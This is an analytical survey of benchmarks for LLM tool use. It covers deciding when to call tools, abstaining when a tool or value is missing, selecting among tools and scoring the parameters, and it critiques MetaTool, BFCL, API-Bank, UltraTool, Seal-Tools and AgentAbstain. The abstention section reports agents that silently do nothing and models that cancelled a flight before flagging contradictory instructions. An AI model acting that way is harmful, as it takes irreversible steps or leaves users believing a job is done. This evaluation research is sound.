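A yes-or-no label also leaves out what the call costs and how much a right answer is worth. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 95% of the time by itself and 99% of the time with a tool. If a call costs one cent, it is worth making only if a right answer is worth more than 25 cents, since 0.01 / (0.99 − 0.95) = 0.25. For the same request, a call could therefore be worth making in an accounting program but not in a quiz game.

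*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by labeling tasks separately for each model. Each model attempts every task without tools. If it succeeds, the task is labeled as not needing a tool for that model, and if it fails, as needing one. A model can pass once by luck, so labels for tasks of medium difficulty are somewhat noisy. But the labels don't go out of date in the same way, because anyone can produce new ones for a new model.

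The When2Tool benchmark has 18 sets of tasks that involve arithmetic, factual knowledge or following a procedure, each at three levels of difficulty. For example, an easy arithmetic task is multiplying 235 by 48, and a hard one is multiplying numbers in the trillions. The hard factual questions are about invented people and events, so the model can't have learned the answers.

Sun and colleagues tested six open-weight models, and all of them overused tools. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, or about two per task. Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly had mixed results. Qwen3-4B made fewer calls, but some of those it cut were ones it needed. Its accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones for each call per task it cut. Llama-3.3-70B made about half a call fewer per easy task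 with no loss of accuracy, and it lost almost no accuracy on hard tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that prompts give only coarse control, which fits the results for the smaller models better than those for Llama-3.3-70B.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations, before it answers, whether it will need a tool. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranks them correctly 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's title says that the models already know, but the classifier might instead be detecting obvious features of the task, such as very long numbers that call for a calculator. It also works within each difficulty level (83 to 96%), so it detects more than the difference between easy and hard tasks. Either way, the activations contain information about whether a tool is needed, and the models don't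 use it well.

### MeCo and MeCa

Li, Li and colleagues at Huawei (2025; a different team from API-Bank's) had already used internal activations for the same decision in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*. Their method, MeCo, asks the model whether it needs a tool and measures its activations as it writes the first word, yes or no. A probe turns these activations into a score for how well the model seems to be judging its own abilities. MeCo then compares the score with thresholds tuned on separate data to decide whether the model needs a tool.

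On MetaTool's awareness test, with a short prompt, MeCo raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 58.3% to 74.0%. But ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 examples raised it to 80.8%, and adding MeCo to the fine-tuned model added only 1.5 points.

In the same experiment, GPT-4-turbo answered identical requests under two prompts. It scored 84.4% when the prompt included reasons for using tools and five examples, and 61.3% when it contained only the instruction and the request. This raises doubts about the test, because a good part of the score reflects how clearly the prompt explains what counts as needing a tool.

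Li and colleagues have two objections to MetaTool's test. It shows the model no tools, whereas in practice a model usually knows what it can call, and it covers only single requests, not conversations. Their own benchmark, MeCa, includes 7,000 queries about tool use, built around 500 invented tools and checked by people. They form six tasks:

| Tools the model sees | Single request | Conversation |
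|---|---|---|
| none | task 1 | task 4 |
| one, which may be irrelevant | task 2 | task 5 |
| two to five | task 3 | task 6 |

MeCa's queries include cases where the model needs no tool, where the right tool is available, and where the right tool is missing. This makes MeCa broader than MetaTool's awareness test, though it has no cases where the user leaves out a required value. MeCa also gives every model the same labels, so they will become outdated, as MetaTool's will.

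Longer prompts didn't always help on MeCa. Adding the reasons and five examples lowered one small model's accuracy on task 3 from 78.7% to 54.3%, although similar advice had helped GPT-4-turbo a lot on MetaTool. Apparently, advice on when a model might need a tool can mislead it when it has to judge particular tools.

### When no tool on offer fits

MetaTool's reliability subtask tests whether a model declines to choose a tool when none of those listed fits the request. For each request, the benchmark excludes the right tool and those most similar to it, then fills the list with tools chosen at random from the rest. The correct answer is "None", which the prompt gives as an option.

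The subtask has 975 requests, five for each of 195 tools. ChatGPT answered 50.35% of them correctly without examples and 78.49% with five examples. Every other model scored under 16% in both conditions, and most scored under 6%. People answered 96% of similar items correctly in a questionnaire. These results are from 2023 and the models are now obsolete, but they show how strong the tendency to pick a tool was.

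Removing the similar tools keeps "None" a fair gold answer, because a tool similar to the right one might have worked. It also makes the subtask easier than real use. If a user asks for a weather forecast and the list offers a calendar and a music player, "None" should be obvious. A tool that only reports past weather would make a harder test, but MetaTool's method tends to remove such tools.

A model could also score 100% on this subtask by always answering "None". Two or three of the five examples in the prompt have "None" as their answer, so part of ChatGPT's 28-point gain may come from answering "None" more often. MetaTool's matching program also records "None" when it finds no listed tool in the answer. Read literally, this rule would give a point to a model that invented a tool, which is one of the failures the subtask is supposed to catch.

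BFCL has many more items of this kind, with 240 in its first version and 884 in its second. In the first of the 240, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 meters and a height of 5 meters, and the model is offered a tool that calculates body mass index. Both calculations use a height, so a model might call the tool by mistake. In the next item, the user wants to solve a quadratic equation, and the model is offered a tool that adds up a list of numbers.

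The gold answer to all 240 items is an empty list, meaning no call. A model that makes no call therefore passes whether it correctly gives the area as 25 square meters, wrongly answers 500, or refuses to help. Many current models can solve both problems without a tool, so a model may make no call because it doesn't need one or because it notices that none of the available tools fits. An item that requires live data no tool can supply would better test whether the model notices that the right tool is missing.

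BFCL accepts an empty answer as correct when no tool should be called, so a model that never called a tool would get 1,124 of the 3,641 items in the first two versions right, or 31%. In the second version alone, it would get 39%. Its failure in the other categories would be obvious, but only if the scores were examined by category.

The missing-function conversations in BFCL's third version are harder than cases where the request and the available function are unrelated, such as a triangle and a body mass index. The simulated system often has other functions closely related to the missing one. If a file system has no function for deleting files, for example, a model might try moving the file somewhere else instead, which the user may not want.

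### When the user leaves out a required value

Of the five benchmarks, only BFCL, in its third version, has items that test how a model handles values missing from the user's request. If a user asks how warm it is without naming a city, a model with a getTemperature function should ask for the city but not for the unit, which is optional.

Deciding whether to ask for a value is harder when it might be available elsewhere. An assistant that can read the user's calendar may be able to find out which city the user is in, and asking would then be a small annoyance. So a fair test item must ensure that the model can't find the value with its other tools. Guessing is the worst response. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents made up arguments when they should have asked for them.

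In 2025, Patil and colleagues summarized BFCL's results on abstention only in general terms. They wrote that the best models do very well on single requests but still struggle when they have to remember context, manage long conversations or "decide when not to act".

### Abstention in newer models

*AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in a pair are the same except for one change, such as a missing value or a missing tool, so the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it does both correctly. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on it in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

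The lazy strategies that work on MetaTool and BFCL fail under this design. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets one case in every pair wrong, so it scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability q gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

There are eight kinds of change. Two correspond to the missing values and missing tools in BFCL, and the others include contradictory instructions and tools that fail. The figures are the percentage of pairs that a model got right:

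| Model | Missing value | Missing tool | Average over all eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 96.7 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3 | 80.0 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 38.0 | 33.0 |
| Average of all 17 models | 51 | 67 | 45.7 |

Most models were better at recognizing a missing tool than a missing value. Comparing both halves of each pair shows where Opus 4.7 lost points. In the missing-tool pairs, it abstained correctly whenever it had solved the ordinary version, so it lost points only on tasks it should have completed. In the missing-value pairs, it failed to abstain properly in about a quarter of those whose ordinary version it had solved.

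These figures are less precise than they look, because each kind of change has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried each task once. A single pair can therefore move a score by about three points. Language models also wrote the tasks, and one of the tested models, GPT-5.4, judged the agents' final replies. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94 as well designed. This supports the quality of the tasks but not the reliability of the judge.

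*AgentAbstain*'s scoring is also stricter than that of BFCL's irrelevance items, because an agent has to say that it is refusing or ask a question. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took no forbidden action but didn't explain themselves either. *AgentAbstain* counts these runs as failures, whereas a checker that looked only for the action would have passed them. Users would probably agree with the stricter rule, because an agent that silently does nothing leaves them thinking the job is done.

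Newer models have come out since this test, but they don't necessarily abstain better. On average, the 17 models got 80.6% of the tasks that required acting right and 59.1% of those that required abstaining. Claude and Gemini models became better at abstaining from one generation to the next, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

A model can also call a tool too early. In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

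## Choosing the right tool from those on offer

Once a model has decided to call a tool, it has to pick one. Selection means choosing from a list that the model can see. Retrieval, the step before it, makes that list. If a user asks for a forecast and the weather tool never reaches the list, retrieval has failed. If the weather tool is on the list and the model picks the calendar, selection has failed. The user gets no forecast either way, and many scores combine the two:

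share of requests that get the right tool = share in which the right tool is on the list × share of those in which the model picks it

A retriever and a model that each succeed 90% of the time therefore produce the right tool 81% of the time.

Selection gets harder as the list grows, as the distractors come to resemble the right tool, and as the descriptions become vaguer. The five benchmarks differ on all of these, mostly because they make their lists in different ways:

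| Test | Where the list comes from | Tools on the list | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, similar choices | the right tool and its nearest neighbors | not stated | the right tool |
| MetaTool, scenarios | fixed lists of popular tools, or of tools for one kind of user | 5, 10 or 15 | the right tool |
| UltraTool | the tools the plan needs, plus distractors | 8 | the right tool for each step |
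| Seal-Tools | a retriever | 5 | each right tool |
| API-Bank, Retrieve+Call | a search with the model's own keywords | 1 per search | the whole call |
| BFCL | supplied with the request | one or several | the whole call |

BFCL uses no retriever in these tests, and its items that offer a single tool involve no choice. In the other items, Patil and colleagues check the tool's name and arguments together, so a model fails the item if it picks the wrong tool or gets an argument wrong.

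### Telling similar tools apart

MetaTool's measure for selection is the correct selection rate (CSR), the share of requests for which the model's choice matches the gold answer:

CSR = (number of requests with a matching choice) / (number of requests)

The gold answer is usually one tool. It is "None" when no tool on the list is right, and a pair of tools when the request needs two. A choice gets credit only if it matches the gold answer exactly.

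For the similar-choice subtask, Huang and colleagues convert every tool's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fill the list with the tools whose embeddings lie closest to that of the right tool. As in the reliability subtask, there are 975 requests. These are some of the 2023 results, with no examples in the prompt and with five:

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
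|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 73.46 | 63.67 |
| ChatGPT | 69.05 | 72.94 |
| Vicuna-13b | 58.23 | 63.15 |
| Llama2-13b | 44.06 | 49.85 |

Vicuna-7b scored highest without examples, but its score fell by almost ten points with them, while every other model improved. Its lead was probably due to a quirk of the prompt. People scored 86% on similar items in a questionnaire.

Huang and colleagues also looked at which wrong tools the models chose. Depending on the model, 44 to 51% of the wrong choices were among the five tools most similar to the right one, and 14 to 20% were the single most similar tool. They take this as a sign that wrong choices often resemble the right tool.

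But every distractor on these lists resembles the right tool by design. On a list of ten tools, like MetaTool's lists for particular users, a model that picked among the nine distractors at random would choose one of the five most similar 56% of the time, more often than any of the eight models did. It would pick the single most similar tool 11% of the time, so the models may favor that one slightly. Answers of "None" and invented names may also have lowered the measured percentages. The figures are therefore weak evidence on whether similarity causes the mistakes.

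Comparing lists of similar tools with mixed lists is more informative. Fang, Mayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *MetaToolAgent* with 155 tools they designed for seven domains, such as office work, education and mobile apps. They drew each list either from one domain or from all seven. ChatGLM3, a small open model, chose correctly 35.35% of the time with single-domain lists and 40.57% with mixed ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these scores to 78.68% and 89.13%, doubling the gap between them.

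The gap probably grew because an answer counted as correct only if it also had the required format. Before fine-tuning, the models often got the format wrong, which had nothing to do with the choice of tool. Fine-tuning removed most of these errors, which made the effect of similarity easier to see. All four models in this comparison did worse with single-domain lists, by 1 to 5 points before fine-tuning and 4 to 11 points after it. These models are small and several years old, so the size of the effect in current models could be quite different.

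### When more than one tool would do

When tools overlap, even a perfect model can only guess which one the gold answer names. If a share s of the requests have k equally good tools, the best score a model can expect is

1 − s × (1 − 1/k)

With two good tools for every fifth request, that is 90%. The missing ten points would look like poor selection.

Huang and colleagues split and merged MetaTool's plugins for this reason. They grouped the plugins by how similar their descriptions were, then decided by hand which to merge. They merged several weather plugins into WeatherTool and 22 plugins into FinanceTool. A plugin that summarized videos, web pages and PDF documents overlapped with both a video tool and a document tool, so they split it and reassigned its requests. Finally, they checked each tool against its ten nearest neighbors for remaining overlap, leaving 195 tools.

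Some tools in the final set still seem to overlap, such as ResearchFinder and ResearchHelper, or TripTool and TripAdviceTool. Humans scored 86%, so some labels may also be doubtful, though careless answers may explain part of the missing 14 points.

Scores from newer models suggest the same. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports similar-choice scores of 79.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 75.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are far stronger than the 2023 ChatGPT, which scored 69.05%, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash barely beat it. The paper's version of the data has 199 tools, so the comparison is approximate. Still, if much better models gain so little, some of the requests they get wrong may have no single right answer.

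Merging also removes a choice that real users face. Someone with three weather tools might care which one is free, which covers rural areas or which responds fastest, and a benchmark with a single merged WeatherTool can't test whether a model chooses accordingly. A benchmark could instead accept any suitable tool. API-Bank partly does this, because Li and colleagues count a call as correct if it makes the same database query or change as the gold call and returns the same result. Seal-Tools has the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues filtered out duplicate tools but describe no step for merging tools that do the same job under different names.

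### Longer lists and different users

MetaTool's scenario subtask uses fixed lists. One set contains the 5, 10 or 15 most popular tools, with 20 requests for each tool. These are the scores without examples:

| Model | 5 tools | 10 tools | 15 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33b | 92.00 | 73.23 | 70.90 |
| ChatGPT | 88.89 | 77.39 | 75.08 |
| ChatGLM2 | 82.29 | 56.19 | 48.07 |
| Random guessing | 20.00 | 10.00 | 6.67 |

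Most of the drop comes between five tools and ten, and fifteen short descriptions hardly make a long text. This casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the models handle long texts poorly.

The longer lists also contain more similar tools, which is another possible explanation. The five most popular tools cover finance, shopping, jobs, travel and documents, which are easy to tell apart. The next five include both ResearchFinder and ResearchHelper. The last five include TripAdviceTool and Discount, which resemble TripTool and ProductSearch, already on the list. The test can't separate the effect of similarity from that of list length.

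Huang and colleagues also made a list of ten tools for each of six kinds of user. ChatGPT scored 83.76% on the list for older people and 66.67% on the one for students. The list for older people has tools for news, maps, weather, diet and restaurant bookings, while the students' list has the two research tools plus noteable, NotesTool and MemoryTool. Huang and colleagues describe such differences in score as a bias in the models, but a person might find the students' list harder too.

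### Choosing with a finished plan

In UltraTool's selection test, Huang and colleagues give the model a correct plan and eight tools, and the model names a tool for each step that needs one. A sample usually needs only a few of these tools, and the rest are distractors. On the Chinese data, GPT-4 chose correctly for 89.22% of the steps and got every step right in 80.70% of the samples. Its English scores were about one percentage point lower.

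Choosing a tool from the plan is easier than choosing from the user's own words, because the plan has already divided the request into small steps. GPT-4 also revised each plan with the tools in view when the benchmark was built, so a step's wording may be close to the description of the tool it needs. If a step is to back up a file and one tool's description is "Used for backing up specified files", matching the two takes little understanding.

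Despite that help, some models scored below chance. Picking one of the eight tools at random for each step would give a local score of 12.5, but LLaMA2-13B scored 5.96. Poor choices alone can't explain a score that low. Many of its answers were probably unreadable or labeled with the wrong step, and such answers score zero. For the lowest-scoring models, the selection score mostly measures whether they can follow the output format.

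### When the retriever misses the tool

Seal-Tools and API-Bank make retrieval part of the test. Wu and colleagues compared two retrievers for Seal-Tools, BM25, which matches keywords, and DPR, which compares embeddings. DPR did better, so it supplies the five candidates for each request. The model's calls then earn precision, recall and F1 for the tools:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
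| GPT-4 | 90.02 | 74.71 | 81.65 |
| LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on Seal-Tools | 82.81 | 77.84 | 80.25 |
| ChatGPT | 83.20 | 74.73 | 78.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.84 | 59.65 | 67.16 |

GPT-4 had clearly higher precision than ChatGPT, but their recall differed by no more than 0.02 points. Two models of different strength are unlikely to miss nearly the same share of tools unless something outside them limits their recall, most likely the retriever.

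Another of Wu and colleagues' experiments supports this. On requests that need several tools, ChatGPT's recall was 73.01% with the retriever's candidates and 92.82% when the list contained exactly the tools it needed. The first figure is 79% of the second, so the retriever may have missed up to about a fifth of the needed tools. It missed fewer if the distractors also lowered ChatGPT's recall.

The retriever did much better when a request needed only one tool. GPT-4's recall on those requests was 96.26%, so the right tool must have been on the list at least that often. Requests that need several tools are harder, according to Wu and colleagues, because researchers developed retrievers like DPR for answering questions, where one good passage is often enough. A request that needs three tools fails if one is missing. If misses are independent, a retriever that finds each tool 90% of the time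 would find all three only 73% of the time.

When the retriever misses a tool, the model's recall still falls, because the gold answer lists every tool the request needs, whether or not the model could see it. Wu and colleagues want to simulate a working agent, and a user whose request fails doesn't care which component caused it, so the score is a fair measure of the whole system. But it hides differences between models, since two models with the same retriever run into the same limit. A model that noticed a tool was missing and said so would also get no credit. Reporting the retriever's own recall next to the model's score would solve most of this.

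In API-Bank's Retrieve+Call test, the model does part of the retrieval itself, by writing the keywords for API Search. That tool compares the embedding of the keywords with the embeddings of all the tools to find the closest one. These are the shares of correct calls when the model has the schemas from the start and when it has to search:

| Model | Call | Retrieve+Call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.40 | 38.52 |
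| GPT-4 | 63.66 | 37.04 |
| Lynx-7B (fine-tuned on API-Bank's training set) | 49.87 | 30.37 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 23.62 | 13.33 |

The Retrieve+Call percentages are consistent with a total of 135 calls, of which GPT-3.5 got 52 right and GPT-4 got 50, a difference too small to be meaningful. The drop in accuracy from Call to Retrieve+Call is much larger, but the two levels use different dialogues, so searching for the tool may not explain all of it.

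Li and colleagues attribute 67.86% of GPT-4's errors to failed retrieval. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 errors, 19 of them retrieval failures, but GPT-4 got 85 calls wrong at the Retrieve+Call level alone. It is unclear how they chose the 28, so the figure supports nothing more precise than "about two thirds".

It is more reasonable to attribute these failures to the model here than in Seal-Tools, because the model writes the keywords. But the search engine also affects the outcome, and API Search returns only one result. If the right tool ranks second, the model sees only the wrong one and would have to notice that and search again. A list of five would still include the right tool, and the model could pick it out.

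### Descriptions and names

A model's only information about a tool is its schema, so the wording can determine which tool it picks. Huang and colleagues found that tools in MetaTool with longer descriptions had higher selection rates, and they conclude that more detail improves selection. But they compared different tools, and those with longer descriptions may also be more distinctive.

Their second experiment is better evidence because it changes the descriptions and keeps the tools the same. GPT-4 and Llama2-70b each rewrote the descriptions, and the eight models chose again. The average selection rate rose by only 0.32% with GPT-4's versions and 0.60% with Llama2-70b's, but individual models changed much more. With GPT-4's versions, Vicuna-33b improved by 14.49% and ChatGLM2 got worse by 10.85%. Huang and colleagues advise developers to choose the rewriting model according to the model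 that will use the tool, but testing the new descriptions on that model would be safer.

Names matter as well. Lee and colleagues noticed that small models often ignore the tools on the list and call a plausible one that doesn't exist. Their method, PA-Tool, leaves the model alone and renames the tools to suit it. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads a tool's description and suggests a name, 32 times, with some randomness.
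2. A program counts, for each suggestion, how many others are nearly the same. Two names are close enough if the number of single-character edits between them is at most a fifth of the length of the longest suggestion.
3. The suggestion with the most near-matches becomes the tool's new name.

Suppose the suggestions for a tool that turns text into ASCII art were ascii_converter, ascii_convert, to_ascii_converter and text_to_ascii. The longest has 18 characters, so the limit is 3.6 edits. The first is two edits from the second and three from the third, which gives it two near-matches. The second and third are five edits apart, so they have one each, and the fourth has none. The tool becomes ascii_converter. (The real tool was called Figlet, and PA-Tool did give it this name.)

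The idea is that a model keeps using names common in its training data. Renaming the tools raised Llama3.1-8B's score on MetaTool's similar-choice subtask from 61.5% to 70.4%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's score with the original names. Across MetaTool's selection tasks, Llama3.1-8B's calls to invented tools fell by 80%. Larger models generally gained less.

Whether familiarity explains the gain is less certain. Two software engineers also renamed the tools by hand, and Llama3.1-8B scored 69.3% with their names. Both Qwen2.5 models did better with the engineers' names than with PA-Tool's, while Llama3.2-3B did much better with PA-Tool's. Llama3.1-8B gained 8.1 points from names made for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.9 from names made for itself. Much of the benefit may come from clearer names. Three people with software experience compared all the old and new names. They preferred the new one in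 just over half of their judgments and the old one in about a tenth.

Developers can also prevent invented tool names by restricting the model's output to names on the list. On RoTBench, another test of tool use, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's selection score from 49.5% to 78.1%, mostly by preventing format errors. Results on MetaTool were mixed, since a model restricted to valid names can still pick the wrong one.

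### Hundreds or thousands of tools

Agents are now often given hundreds of tools at once, but none of the five benchmarks tests models with that many. The first problem is the space the tools take up. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. At that rate, 1,000 tools would take up nearly a million tokens, not counting the user's request.

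Accuracy also falls as the number of tools grows. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model shown every tool in a set from ToolBench picked the right one 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. Retrieving 15 candidates and showing the model only those gave better results than showing it all 640. With a set of Alibaba Cloud tools, the schemas no longer fit in the prompt once there were 752 tools.

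The two figures can also be used to estimate roughly how good a retriever has to be. If the model picks correctly from 15 candidates 92.4% of the time, retrieval beats the full list when the right tool is among the 15 more than 78.2 / 92.4 ≈ 85% of the time. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, because a retriever returns similar tools, which are harder to choose between.

Larger tool sets seem mainly to make it harder for models to choose the right tool. *JTPRO* (2026) compared sets of 500 and 1,000 tools, and the models picked the right tool less often from the larger set. When they did pick it, they still filled in its parameters well.

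The harm from adding tools to a list varies. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites losses of 7 to 85% as catalogues grow, and *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites work in which accuracy also fell when the added tools were similar to those already there. Adding 100 chemistry tools should do little harm to an assistant that books trains, while ten more booking tools might do a lot.

A retriever's score can mislead when the pool of tools is small. A retriever that randomly returns 50 of 58 tools will include the right one 86% of the time. *The 99% Success Paradox* argues for measuring how much better a retriever does than chance. By that standard, including the right tool among five picked from Seal-Tools' 4,076 is a real achievement, since random picks would include it about once in 800 tries.

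Stronger models don't always need a shorter list. *TRACER* (2026) describes a retriever that considers an agent's earlier steps, and tests it by giving the model the correct history at each step and checking its next choice. On a set of 128 tools, three of four models did better when shown five tools than when shown all 128, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.7 points. Grok-4 did slightly worse with five, but by less than the normal variation between test runs. On a banking benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 scored 3.4 and 2.1 points lower with the best version of the retriever than with the full list. The other two models did at least as well with the retriever, so the right length depends on both the tools and the model.

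## Filling in the parameters so that the call fits the schema

Once a model has chosen getTemperature, it still has to turn "How warm is it in Shanghai this morning?" into values that the tool can use. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, call this slot filling. The result has to be right at three levels:

| Level | What it requires | A call that fails there |
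|---|---|---|
| Readable | a program can parse the output | `{"api": "getTemperature", "parameters": {"location": "Shanghai"` (no closing brackets) |
| Schema-valid | the names exist, the types are right and no required parameter is missing | `{"api": "getTemperature", "parameters": {"city": "Shanghai"}}` |
| Right values | each value is what the user meant | `{"api": "getTemperature", "parameters": {"location": "Beijing"}}` |

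An unreadable or invalid call usually produces an error message, so the program can prompt the model to try again. But a call for Beijing's temperature when the user asked about another city runs normally and returns a temperature, and the user may never notice the mistake.

MetaTool tests none of this. The other four benchmarks do, each with its own scoring rule.

### Seal-Tools: counting parameters

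Wu and colleagues first compute format accuracy, the share of answers that are in the correct format. They then compute precision, recall and F1 for the parameters, but the formulas in their appendix contain an apparent mistake. The formulas for parameters are the same as those for tools:

parameter precision = correct tools / predicted tools

parameter recall = correct tools / gold tools

If the scoring program worked this way, the parameter scores would equal the tool scores, and they don't. The published figures also show that the program must have calculated parameter recall on single-tool requests out of 492, not out of the number of tools. The test set has 294 such requests, according to *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), so any recall over tools has to be a whole number divided by 294. GPT-4's tool recall on these requests,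 96.26%, is 283/294. Its parameter recall, 85.16%, falls between 250/294 (85.03%) and 251/294 (85.37%), but it matches 419/492. Every other model's parameter recall on these requests is also a whole number divided by 492.

So the gold answers to the 294 requests almost certainly contain 492 parameters, and the formulas should read:

parameter precision = parameters the model got right / parameters the model gave

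parameter recall = parameters the model got right / parameters in the gold answer

Seal-Tools describes its evaluation as deterministic and mentions no partial credit, so a parameter presumably counts as right only if its name and value both match the gold answer exactly.

Precision is useful here because models tend to add extra parameters. Judging by their scores on the 294 requests, ChatGPT gave 556 parameters and got 413 right, while GPT-4 gave 511 and got 419 right. They got nearly the same number right, but ChatGPT gave 64 more parameters than the gold answers contain, and GPT-4 gave 19 more.

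Seal-Tools does not separately score whether a call fits the schema. An invented parameter name, a missing required parameter and a wrong value, such as the wrong city, all lower the same scores. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) criticizes Seal-Tools for reporting only an overall match rate, and introduces a benchmark that scores each field and grades every item by difficulty.

### UltraTool: partial credit for similar text

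In UltraTool's test, the model receives a finished plan, the tools, and the name of the right tool for each step. It only has to fill in the arguments, so the test separates this skill from tool selection better than the other benchmarks do.

Huang and colleagues compare the model's arguments with the gold ones by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They normalize it so that long and short texts are comparable. The usual way to do this, with 1 as a perfect score, is

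similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

A step gets this similarity as its score if the model labeled the step correctly, and zero otherwise. The test has only a local score. Huang and colleagues chose a similarity measure because people can write the same value in many ways.

It isn't entirely clear which texts the program compares. Huang and colleagues refer to argument values, but their formula covers everything the model wrote for a step, including the parameter names. If the program follows the formula, a model also earns credit for copying the names correctly.

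### API-Bank: comparing what the call does

In API-Bank, Li and colleagues count a model's call as correct if it performs the same database queries or changes as the gold call and returns the same results. They use text similarity only to compare the replies that a model writes after a call with a reference reply, so Wu and colleagues are wrong to write that API-Bank considers only text similarity.

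Of the four rules, this one is closest to what a user cares about, because it ignores any difference in wording that the tool ignores. But the score depends on how an engineer wrote the tool. Search tools are a particular problem because their recorded results cover only the queries in the test dialogues, so a model that words an equally good query differently could get nothing back.

Li and colleagues also analyzed the errors of Lynx, the small model they fine-tuned. Nearly a third of its errors involved the parameters: 16.40% were calls that caused an exception in the tool's code, 8.47% had invalid inputs, and 6.88% were unreadable. Lynx sometimes passed a placeholder instead of a value, wrote a date in the wrong format, or gave a company's name to a tool that needed the company's stock code. Checking the call against the schema may not catch the last mistake, because a name and a code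 are both text.

GPT-4 had a different formatting problem. It sometimes made several calls at once, which the prompt forbade, and the program couldn't parse the answer. Li and colleagues counted this as a false call format, although each call might have been fine on its own.

### BFCL: AST matching with lists of accepted values

For BFCL's single-request items, Patil and colleagues' checker parses each call without running it and compares the parts with a gold answer, which can list several accepted values for each parameter. The steps below follow a copy of the checker in *feat*, a code change that added BFCL to Llama Stack, Meta's open-source toolkit for AI applications.

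1. The checker parses the output as a list of calls, such as `[getTemperature(location='Shanghai')]`. If it can't, the item fails.
2. It counts the calls. If the gold answer has several parallel calls, the model must make the same number, in any order.
3. It checks the tool's name.
4. It checks that every required parameter is there.
5. It checks that each parameter the model gave appears in both the schema and the gold answer. One extra parameter fails the call.
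6. It checks the type of each value. In Python, a whole number passes where the schema asks for a decimal, but a decimal doesn't pass for a whole number, and neither does the text "5".
7. It looks for each value in the list of accepted values. For text, it first ignores capitals and removes spaces and the characters `, . / - _ * ^`.
8. It checks the parameters that the model left out. The model may omit one only if its list of accepted values includes an empty entry.

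For the request about Shanghai, a gold answer might look like this:

| Parameter | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| location | Shanghai; Shanghai, China |
| unit | Celsius; (empty) |
| time_of_day | morning |

With this gold answer, a call with the location "SHANGHAI" and the time "Morning" passes, whether or not it specifies Celsius. A call without the time of day fails even though the schema marks that parameter as optional, because the user mentioned the morning and the list of accepted times has no empty entry. A call with "Shanghai Municipality" also fails, because the list of accepted locations doesn't include it.

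Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested the best function-calling models on a subset of BFCL with reworded requests and concluded that existing evaluation methods have critical weaknesses. One likely weakness is the lists of accepted values, which cover the answers that someone expected for the original wording. If a reworded request contains "the Big Apple" and the model uses that as the value, the call will be marked wrong when the list has only "New York" and "NYC", though many tools might accept it.

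Removing punctuation can also cause the opposite error, where the checker accepts a wrong value. The removal is meant to make "April 1, 2024" match "April 1 2024". But without leading zeros, 2024-11-2 (November 2) and 2024-1-12 (January 12) both become 2024112, so the checker would accept one for the other. The strings "1.5" and "15" also become identical. Values with a numeric type are unaffected, because the checker doesn't remove anything from them. Such mistakes are probably rare.

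If a tool takes a list, such as several cities, and the model gives the items in a different order from the gold answer, the call fails unless the accepted values include that order too.

### One answer under four rules

Suppose the gold location is "Shanghai" and the model writes "Shanghai, China". Most people would accept this. The four rules treat it very differently.

Seal-Tools appears to use exact matching, which gives the value no credit. If the model also gave the right time of day, one of its two parameters is correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

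For UltraTool, changing "Shanghai" to "Shanghai, China" takes seven insertions and the longer text has 15 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 7/15, or about 0.53. If the program also compares the parameter's name, as in `{"location": "Shanghai"}`, the longer text has 31 characters and the similarity rises to 0.77.

Under API-Bank's rule, whether a call with the city "Shanghai, China" passes depends on the tool's code. The call fails if the code looks for a city with exactly that name, because it finds nothing, but passes if the code removes the country first. In BFCL, the call passes only if "Shanghai, China" is on the list of accepted values, because removing the comma and the space leaves "shanghaichina".

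Dates make the differences clearer. Suppose a user wants to book a room for March 15, 2024, and the gold value is "2024-03-15":

| Gold value | Model's value | Seal-Tools (exact match) | UltraTool (similarity) | API-Bank | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Shanghai, China | 0 | 0.53 | depends on the tool's code | passes if listed |
| Shanghai | shanghai | 0 | 0.88 | depends on the tool's code | passes |
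| 2024-03-15 | 2024-03-16 | 0 | 0.90 | fails | fails |
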